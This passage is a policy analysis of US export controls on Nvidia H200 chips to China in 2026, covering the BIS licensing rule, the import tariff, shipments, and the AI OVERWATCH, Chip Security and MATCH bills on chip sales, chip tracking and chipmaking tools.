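Nvidia made a similar argument. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks had defended H20 sales as a way to hold back Huawei. The H200 is a better chip, so it should take more customers from Huawei.

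China hawks wanted to keep Chinese AI developers short of computing power, and objected that a better chip would also help those developers more. The H200 would have exceeded the limit John Moolenaar proposed in July, which allowed only chips slightly better than China's own. Almost a year after Trump's decision, Chinese chips still did not match some of the H200's capabilities, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

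By mid-January Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy, according to a headline in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). If Beijing was refusing the chips to protect Huawei, Chinese officials evidently agreed with Sacks that American sales would hold Huawei back. But the refusal also meant that his policy could not work without Beijing's cooperation. It is also hard to reconcile with the hawks' expectation that the chips would help China a great deal. The most likely explanation is that Chinese internet companies wanted computing power immediately, while their government cared more about having its own chip industry.

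### How the H200 compares

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The table compares the manufacturers' published specifications with the limits BIS adopted in January 2026.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 performance limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
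| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| BIS limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 | |

The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, the H200 could produce at most about 69 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 57 on the H20.

Unlike the H20, the H200 is also good at training models. A B200 still has 2.3 times the H200's computing power and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. Trump kept Nvidia's newest generation from China but gave up most of the performance gap that the H20 had preserved.

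BIS seems to have set its computing limit to fit AMD's chip, which is less than 1 percent below it. The H200 is well below the limit.

### The January 2026 rule

Under the rule that BIS published on January 15, a chip within both limits could get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. To qualify, the exporter had to certify that it met a long list of conditions, including a limit on volume:

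TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers

The American total counted every unit shipped for use in the United States from a chip's commercial launch to the date of the application, so an old chip that had sold well there had a large allowance. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sent up to 500,000 to China.

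A chip made only for China had an allowance of zero. BIS also limited the easier review to products already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia could not respond with another design made for China, like the A800 or the H20.

The exporter also had to show that the sale would not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia had spent the autumn fighting a comparable test in the GAIN AI Act. The BIS version did not require Nvidia to offer the chips to Americans first, and BIS could drop it without congressional approval. Read literally, the BIS test was still strict. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so Nvidia could more easily certify sales of existing stock than of newly made H200s.

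An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States had to check every shipment in the country, though it could test just a sample from each batch. It had to confirm that the chips' computing power, memory and links did not exceed the figures in the application. BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients would then lose the easier review until they found another laboratory.

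The remaining conditions concerned the customer. The exporter had to confirm that the chips were not for military or intelligence users, including those who might rent them remotely, and describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers. If the buyer rented out computing power, the application had to list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A cloud company also needed permission from BIS to give an undisclosed user the weights of a model trained on the chips.

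Most of this information would come from the buyer. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, but neither BIS nor Nvidia can easily see who is using a server in a Chinese data centre.

The rule also kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

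### Collecting the 25 percent

The government collected its share through an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the government had raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds alongside the BIS rule.

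Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the easier review applied only to exports from the United States. H200s shipped directly from Taiwan still faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to send chips made in Taiwan through the United States, which they would not normally enter on their way to China. There, customs charged a 25 percent duty and a laboratory tested the chips before Nvidia could send them on.

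Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, so the arrangement raises money only if the government withholds that refund. If customs valued a shipment at its $1 billion sale price, the government would collect $250 million. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers. Nvidia could afford to absorb the cost because its revenue was four times its production costs, but doing so made the H200 less attractive to sell than a Blackwell chip that an American customer was waiting for.

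### The legal objections to the tariff

The tariff deals fairly well with the first objection to the 15 percent plan, that the Export Control Reform Act bans fees connected with licence applications. Customs charges the duty on imports under a separate law, whether or not BIS has approved a licence. A challenger could reply that the tariff is in effect a licence fee, because BIS wrote the rule that requires the chips to pass through the United States.

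The constitutional objection is harder to answer. The Export Clause forbids taxes on exports, and the government can argue that it is taxing an import. But routing the chips through the United States weakens what was probably the government's best defence of the 15 percent plan, that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state. An H200 that enters the country for testing and then goes to China plainly does leave one. The tariff also looks more like an export tax the more narrowly it applies to chips that are only passing through.

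Section 232 also requires the president to connect the tariff to a threat from imports, and it is hard to see how an H200 endangers American security by passing briefly through a laboratory before leaving the country. The government could argue that the tariff is part of a wider effort to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and courts have usually deferred to presidents on such questions.

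The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15 percent share. Nvidia had refused to pay that share without a statute or regulation, and the tariff had one. An importer that pays a tariff also has a specific sum to claim back in court, though Nvidia still had little reason to sue while it wanted more licences.

### From approval to delivery

In January, Chinese officials told customs agents not to let H200s into the country and told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary, for instance for research with universities, according to a Reuters report cited in HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. By the end of the month, China had approved purchases by some leading companies. A national security review in Washington was then holding up the export licences, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*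 (2026). Chinese customers were waiting to see the conditions before placing orders.

On February 24, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Nvidia received a licence that month to ship "small amounts" to specific customers, but told investors it did not know whether China would let the chips in.

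Nvidia's production plans changed with the politics. In early March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to its next generation, Vera Rubin, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Less than two weeks later, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers, had received orders and was restarting production.

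By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Nvidia had still shipped nothing, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). On July 14 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

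Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running models, according to AsiaOne. This was a sensible way to ration imports, because Nvidia's chips were hardest to replace with Huawei's in training.

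ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, and its rule still made it very difficult to sell to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. The two governments' restrictions therefore left Hong Kong as almost the only place for the chips, but the city lacked the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out.

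### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia reports these sales under "Hopper", the generation that includes both the H200 and the H20.

| Period | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to mid-May 2026 | No H200 shipments reported | – |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | under $0.9 billion | under 1% |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |
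| Company forecast for the next quarter | none | 0% |

The October figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and its share is based on the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion, so its licensed sales to China equalled about two days of revenue.

Weak demand does not explain these numbers. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

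Reuters also reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those sales amount to 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either the estimate, which came from two unnamed people, was too high, or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold.

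### Why Nvidia stopped

On November 17 Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say when shipments had ended, why, or whether they would resume. Nvidia had sold some during the quarter that ended on October 25, so it probably decided to stop in the autumn.

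Beijing's import limits are an obvious explanation. If hundreds of thousands of chips were already stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to pay a 25 percent tariff to send more. Nvidia had already said in its accounts for the quarter to July that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the chips it had licences for, and it had taken a $0.4 billion charge on unsold H200s and supplies.

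Changes at Nvidia and in Washington fit the timing of the halt better than Beijing's import limits do. Beijing had limited imports all year, and Nvidia stopped just after its best quarter for these sales. Huang, who had done more than anyone to win permission for the sales, had resigned the previous week, and the US government had issued new export restrictions the day before Kress spoke. Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

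The new leadership may have decided that a business worth 2 percent of data-centre revenue did not justify the political trouble. This is a reasonable guess, and it is compatible with the import limits, since the leadership would have been more willing to accept the trouble if China had been buying $10 billion of chips a quarter.

### What the permission was worth

Nvidia's licensed sales to China were at most $3.3 billion across the two quarters. The tariff would have taken up to $0.8 billion of that if customs valued the chips at their sale price. The charge on unsold stock would have taken another $0.4 billion. That leaves roughly $2 billion before subtracting the cost of making the chips it sold. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the same year, and sales to China contributed little to the increase.

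The permission looked more valuable in December 2025, when nobody knew how Beijing would respond. Huang had estimated Nvidia's opportunity in China at $50 billion a year. A one-in-ten chance of winning that business would have been worth $5 billion in expected annual revenue, far more than Nvidia spent on lobbying. Nvidia could also apply for more licences under the resulting regulation if Beijing changed its mind. But China hawks in Congress could attack H200 sales much more easily than H20 sales.

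The $2.4 billion sale was trivial in Nvidia's accounts, but Chinese customers may have gained more from it because China is short of advanced chips. If the money bought about 96,000 H200s, those chips have as much computing power as 640,000 H20s, and nearly twice as much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country such as Poland import under ordinary licences over three years. Many of the chips may still be in Hong Kong.

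## Bills to limit chip sales and track chips, January to October 2026

Ten days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to give Congress a say in such sales. Supporters promoted it alongside the Chip Security Act, an older proposal to make companies check that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. The committee approved both with hardly any opposition, and in July senators put them in a package of changes to the 2027 defence bill. Nvidia and AMD then asked the White House to get them removed or weakened, an approach that had worked against the GAIN AI Act the previous autumn.

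### What AI OVERWATCH would forbid

Mast's June 2026 text, published in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), divides data-centre chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell "restricted" chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies headquartered there. It could license the other "covered" chips only after giving Congress 30 days to object.

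A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, the same limit BIS used in its January rule. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at 36,000, is over the limit, and the H200, at 15,800, is under it. Mast also restricted any data-centre chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore keep applying to sell the H200, but could not replace it with a newer chip with the same performance.

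The covered chips include the H200 and, because of its fast memory, the H20. Before approving a sale, BIS would have to send Congress the application, the proposed licence and several certifications. One is that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS would find that hard to certify for the largest customers, given that Mast calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies". Another certification is that the sale would not harm America's lead in total computing power. Any chip shipped to China narrows that lead slightly, so a strict official could refuse every application.

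Congress could pass a joint resolution to block a sale that the president's own officials had approved, but the president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Mast modelled the procedure on the review of foreign arms sales, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way. As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) included a fast-track procedure for bringing a resolution to a vote. The June text dropped it, so party leaders could let the 30 days run out without a vote. The certifications would probably restrict sales more than the votes would.

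The act would also cancel existing licences on the day it became law. BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The June text set no deadline for the strategy, so officials could make the pause short or long. They would have to assess whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, as the administration's case for the H20 and H200 assumed.

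The bills' terms changed several times. Bloomberg Government reported in *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) that the version approved in January banned Blackwell sales for at least two years. The December 2026 terms in the table come from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), published just after the bills were cleared for the final defence bill.

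| | Introduced, December 2025 | House text, June 2026 | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | No separate ban | Banned; limits fixed until 24 months after the strategy | Banned for at least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | 30-day review with fast-track votes | 30-day review (60 days in summer), no fast track | 30-day review |
| Remote use of chips abroad | No licence rule | No licence rule | Covered |

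Mast also loosened the bill's requirement on American supply. At first, BIS would have had to certify that there was enough high-bandwidth memory and other components to meet all American demand. That memory was scarce, so BIS could have approved almost no sales. The June text required only that a sale not harm American supply. It kept the licence exemption for trusted American companies operating abroad, which had appealed to Microsoft and Amazon when it was part of the GAIN AI Act.

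### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a Blackwell chip may be able to rent one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. Export controls mainly cover shipping the hardware, which in this case a Malaysian or American company has legally imported. The Chinese customer sends its data over the internet and downloads the results.

Renting out chips is less risky than selling them in one respect, because the owner can cut the customer off. This matters much more when the customer needs the chips every day to run its models than when it uses them for training, since it can keep the finished model after the rental ends.

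In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let BIS control remote access to AI chips through the cloud. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), sent in June by supporters of tighter controls, listed such access among the ways China was catching up. Mast's June text still required no licence for remote access, though it would have made trusted American companies screen their customers and set security standards for it.

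By December, AI OVERWATCH included language on remote use backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The Commerce Department had already issued an interim final rule in mid-November (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The rule restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The main reason to want a statute as well is that the department can revise its own rule without congressional approval.

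### How a location check works

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a reliable way of telling whether chips sent abroad had illegally reached China or another arms-embargoed country. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Huizenga's June 2026 text, a second House Rules Committee document titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offers several methods:

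- inspectors could visit a data centre and count the chips;
- an American company that controls the chips could periodically attest that none were missing;
- a trusted "landmark" server could check a chip's location by exchanging messages with it.

The last method relies on the speed of light. The server sends a chip a message, the chip replies in a way that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

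maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away (300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2). A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the real distances are shorter than the maximum the formula gives.

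A slow reply is much less informative, because network congestion can delay a message from a chip that is where it should be. The check could detect a smuggled server, but it cannot show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company renting a server in Malaysia.

Sponsors had weakened the bill since August 2025, when its text would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export (House Rules Committee, 2025). Under the June version, a cloud company could rely on audits or attestations and leave its chips unchanged. Faisal describes the December terms as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

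The June text gave the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and it met other conditions, including giving Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the version the committee approved in March would cost the government $12 million through 2031. Chip designers and their customers would bear the larger cost.

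### The smuggling cases

Supporters of the Chip Security Act pointed to a series of federal prosecutions. *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* reported that recent cases involved billions of dollars in AI chips.

Most of that money comes from the alleged $2.5 billion Super Micro scheme. Prosecutors charged three people in that case in March 2026 with conspiring to violate export control law. In a case announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with export violations, smuggling and money laundering, and alleged that the four had received about $3.9 million from China. The two people arrested in California in August 2025 faced export charges over shipments worth tens of millions of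 dollars.

The Super Micro case alone involves about as much money as Nvidia's best quarter of licensed sales to China, but the prosecutions may cover only a small part of the smuggling. David Feith's middle estimate, given to the Senate, was that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would have cost about $16.5 billion, or about six times the total in the four cases. The comparison is rough because the case totals are for whole servers and the estimate of smuggled chips is very uncertain.

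Investigators built these cases without location checks, but finding a diversion early is more useful than prosecuting someone after the chips have reached China. An opponent could still cite the cases as proof that existing powers are enough. The act would do less about chips already abroad, because its requirements apply when someone exports or transfers a chip.

### Should Congress review each sale?

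The industry and its allies objected that Congress should not approve or reject individual sales. They argued that licensing officers have technical and intelligence information that most members of Congress lack. Licensing review can already take 90 days, and they warned that a buyer facing another month of uncertainty might buy elsewhere. They also argued that congressional review would make it harder for a president to offer chips in a deal with Beijing.

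In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast replied that Congress has reviewed major arms sales since 1976 and that AI chips can also shift military power. Members would not have to approve each sale, since a licence could go ahead if they did nothing.

The workload for Congress looks manageable. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 applications a year, so Congress might receive roughly two a week if BIS wanted to approve them all. The loss of presidential bargaining power is a more serious drawback, but supporters of the bill regard it as a benefit. Democrats had complained since the H20 reversal that Trump was trading away security controls.

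### Would tracking drive customers away?

Nvidia also worried that foreign customers would distrust chips that report their location to the US government. It had some reason to worry, because the Chinese government had cited American tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025.

Huizenga's text addresses part of this concern by stating that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a feature that limits where a chip will run, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But the clause does not forbid such requirements. The text also lets the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported data-centre chip, which a foreign government might reasonably dislike even if the chip contained no new parts.

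In June, Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology had argued the act would make American chip firms more competitive. The tracking companies could expect new business from such a law, but it might also help chip firms, because customers who can prove where their chips are might get licences more easily. The act also asks the department to consider looser country restrictions for chips with security mechanisms.

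On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This undercut its earlier objection, because a company that thought any tracking would ruin its foreign sales would be unlikely to require it. Nvidia may, however, have preferred a system it controlled to one designed by BIS.

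### The January campaign

Conservative activists attacked AI OVERWATCH on social media in the days before the committee voted on January 21. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Another post claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hired former Biden staff to push the issue. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied "Correct" to that post.

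Anthropic employed former Biden officials, and Amodei publicly opposed H200 sales that same week. But Mast and all six original cosponsors were Republicans, and three of them chaired full House committees. Mast presented the bill as support for Trump, whom he praised for keeping Blackwell chips from China.

The campaign made little difference in committee, which approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. The committee also approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, a week after the Super Micro indictment. American Compass gives that vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

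### Into the defence bill

Support in the Senate also crossed party lines. In February, Elizabeth Warren said she and Jim Banks were reworking the GAIN AI Act to include a two-year ban on Blackwell sales, and that she would join Tom Cotton's chip-tracking bill, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). A Senate version of AI OVERWATCH followed on April 30.

In mid-July Banks announced that he had secured the act's place in the Senate defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes for senators to adopt together, which also contained the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. According to a news report published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), negotiators had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, and all three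 measures faced significant opposition in the tech industry.

That week, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the Iran war. The chip measures were therefore in the package, but the full Senate had not voted on them. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

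The delay gave both sides time to lobby. In August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep the measures in the final bill. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the measures.

### Nvidia and AMD turn to the White House

By late September, Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to get lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions, according to a Politico report cited in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The companies repeated the industry's argument that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chipmaking. That argument applies better to a ban on the H200 than to one on Blackwell, which the administration was already keeping from China. But AI OVERWATCH would also have cancelled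 the companies' existing licences and kept newer chips out of China even if Trump later decided to allow them.

Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su attended a state dinner for President Xi Jinping that month, and a week later Huang was due at the White House to discuss AI with Trump and Johnson. Before Xi's visit, Warren had written to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

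The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had interests in the defence bill beyond chip sales. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent on October 6, urged the House and Senate to agree on a final bill. The first changes it requested concerned limits on share buybacks by defence contractors and the government's rights to contractors' technical data. These came ahead of any request about chips, although the Chamber had warned for years about the cost of cutting trade with China.

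## The MATCH Act and chipmaking tools, 2026

The third bill in the Senate package, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a few months to match US limits on sales of chipmaking tools to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own limits to their companies. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on April 2, 2026, and Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the Senate version. American toolmakers had complained for years that when US rules barred them from a sale, foreign rivals took it. The bill addresses that complaint, but it would also stop some sales that American companies still make.

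### Which tools and which fabs

The bill contains two separate restrictions. One depends on the machine. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the text as introduced, governments would refuse licences to ship certain tools anywhere in China, except to existing fabs owned by foreign companies. The tools included:

- every deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machine, however accurately it lines up layers;
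- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures;
- tools that deposit cobalt or make vertical connections through a chip;
- any other tool that no Chinese company makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

The other restriction depends on the customer and would block almost any item containing American technology from going to a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, or to any Chinese toolmaker. It would also cover every plant run by the Chinese chipmakers CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). Lawmakers wanted to cover whole companies because a chipmaker could buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

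### The deadline for allies

American officials would first have to negotiate. After 150 days they would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had matched the controls, or name the countries that had not. BIS would then have to extend US jurisdiction over tools from any countries named.

The bill covers any foreign machine that has some controlled American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology. This test is much like the one in BIS's December 2024 rule, but it doesn't exempt the Netherlands and Japan. BIS could also restrict the use of American components, such as the light sources ASML makes in San Diego for its machines.

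Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking verifiable steps. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December, the deadline without an extension would fall at the end of May 2027. That would be faster than the last major set of Dutch controls, which took about a year to go from political agreement to full effect.

### The April rewrite

Baumgartner loosened the bill within three weeks. The table compares the first version with the substitute he prepared for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

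| | Introduced, April 2 | Committee text, April 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for restricted sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence needed; policy of denial | Licence needed; no policy of denial |
| Cryogenic etching tools | All covered | No blanket coverage |
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | Five, plus their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US rules already restricted them |

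The bill would still cover Huawei and Hua Hong fabs if they made advanced chips. It also kept immersion lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* described the core proposals as intact.

The new text also said that nothing in the act directed officials to hold American companies to controls that allies did not match in practice. The Semiconductor Industry Association had requested something close to this since 2023, though the text does not show who asked for the clause. Another new clause required officials to let companies submit information confidentially while officials decided which tools and fabs to cover, so much of the lobbying over those lists would not appear in a public docket.

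The committee approved the bill on April 22. The bill had 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). An unsigned explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, gives the vote as 36 to 8.

### Why tools may matter more than chips

Supporters of the bill argue that a tool is worth more to China than a chip because it keeps producing. A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an immersion machine makes 4,000 exposures a day, a wafer of AI chips needs 40 of them, and each wafer yields 20 working chips:

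4,000 × 365 ÷ 40 = 36,500 wafers a year

36,500 × 20 = 730,000 chips a year

These assumptions are round numbers, but the result is more than three times the 200,000 AI chips that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. The machine could do the same work again the next year.

The calculation also raises a problem for supporters. China has already imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026). If one machine can do this much, a shortage of lithography machines probably did not hold Huawei back in 2025. Low yields, scarce memory and gaps in other equipment are more likely explanations. A ban on new immersion machines would limit how far China could expand in later years but would do little about the machines it already has.

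### From a servicing ban to a licence

A ban on servicing would affect those installed machines, which need constant attention from ASML, according to the primer. Lasers and optical parts wear out, and a scanner that drifts by a few nanometres can ruin the wafers passing through it. ASML has the spare parts, diagnostic software and engineers who know the machine. A Chinese fab could strip some scanners for parts to keep others running, but its output would probably fall.

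The bill defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration and repair, in person or online, as well as software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on adjusting a production process. Under the first version, an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not have helped a restricted fab by video call.

The Senate bill had the same policy of refusing servicing licences. The House committee's version dropped that policy but kept the licence requirement, and negotiators for the two chambers later took a similar approach. According to Faisal, the December terms require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China, and the deadline for allies went back to 150 days.

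This was a large concession on paper, but its value depends on how BIS handles the license applications. BIS could approve routine repairs and refuse help with advanced production, or it could let applications wait while machines sit idle. Licensing also lets US officials keep some leverage over a fab that still depends on foreign engineers, whereas a ban would give the fab a strong reason to train its own.

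It is hard to say who secured the change. The House text softened in April, before the Dutch government's most public efforts in November. Those efforts may have helped keep the softer terms in the final negotiations, but they came too late to be the source of those terms.

### What American toolmakers gain and lose

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA already face tight limits on sales to advanced Chinese fabs, so the customer restriction would mostly affect ASML and Tokyo Electron. Together, those two sold about five times as much to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 as the three American companies did.

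The American toolmakers would not pick up those sales, because the same restrictions would apply to them, but they would benefit indirectly. Tokyo Electron would have less Chinese revenue to spend on research, and Chinese fabs could no longer avoid US rules by choosing a Japanese etching machine. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, includes an endorsement predicting that the next decade of growth in chip manufacturing would happen in the United States and allied countries. American toolmakers and their foreign competitors could all sell freely to fabs there.

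The restriction on machines is more dangerous for the three companies, because it applies to ordinary Chinese fabs, where they still do a lot of business. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines* puts their 2025 revenue from China at about $19 billion. That seems about right, since Applied and Lam together had roughly $14 billion in revenue there in their 2025 fiscal years. But the $19 billion covers all their sales in China, including tools that Chinese companies can already match and sales to foreign-owned fabs, which the bill exempts. The actual loss would depend on which tools officials put on the list.

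Under the test for that list, a company could lose the whole Chinese market if its machine has no good Chinese equivalent, but might keep selling if it has a capable Chinese competitor. KLA may therefore be at greater risk than Lam or Applied, because Chinese toolmakers have made more progress in etching and deposition than in inspection. The test would also give companies a reason to tell officials how good their Chinese competitors are, which the committee text would let them do in confidence.

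The bill is also awkward for SEMI, the toolmakers' trade group. SEMI has asked for joint controls with allies in the past, but the controls in this bill would reduce some members' sales in order to treat others fairly.

### What ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose

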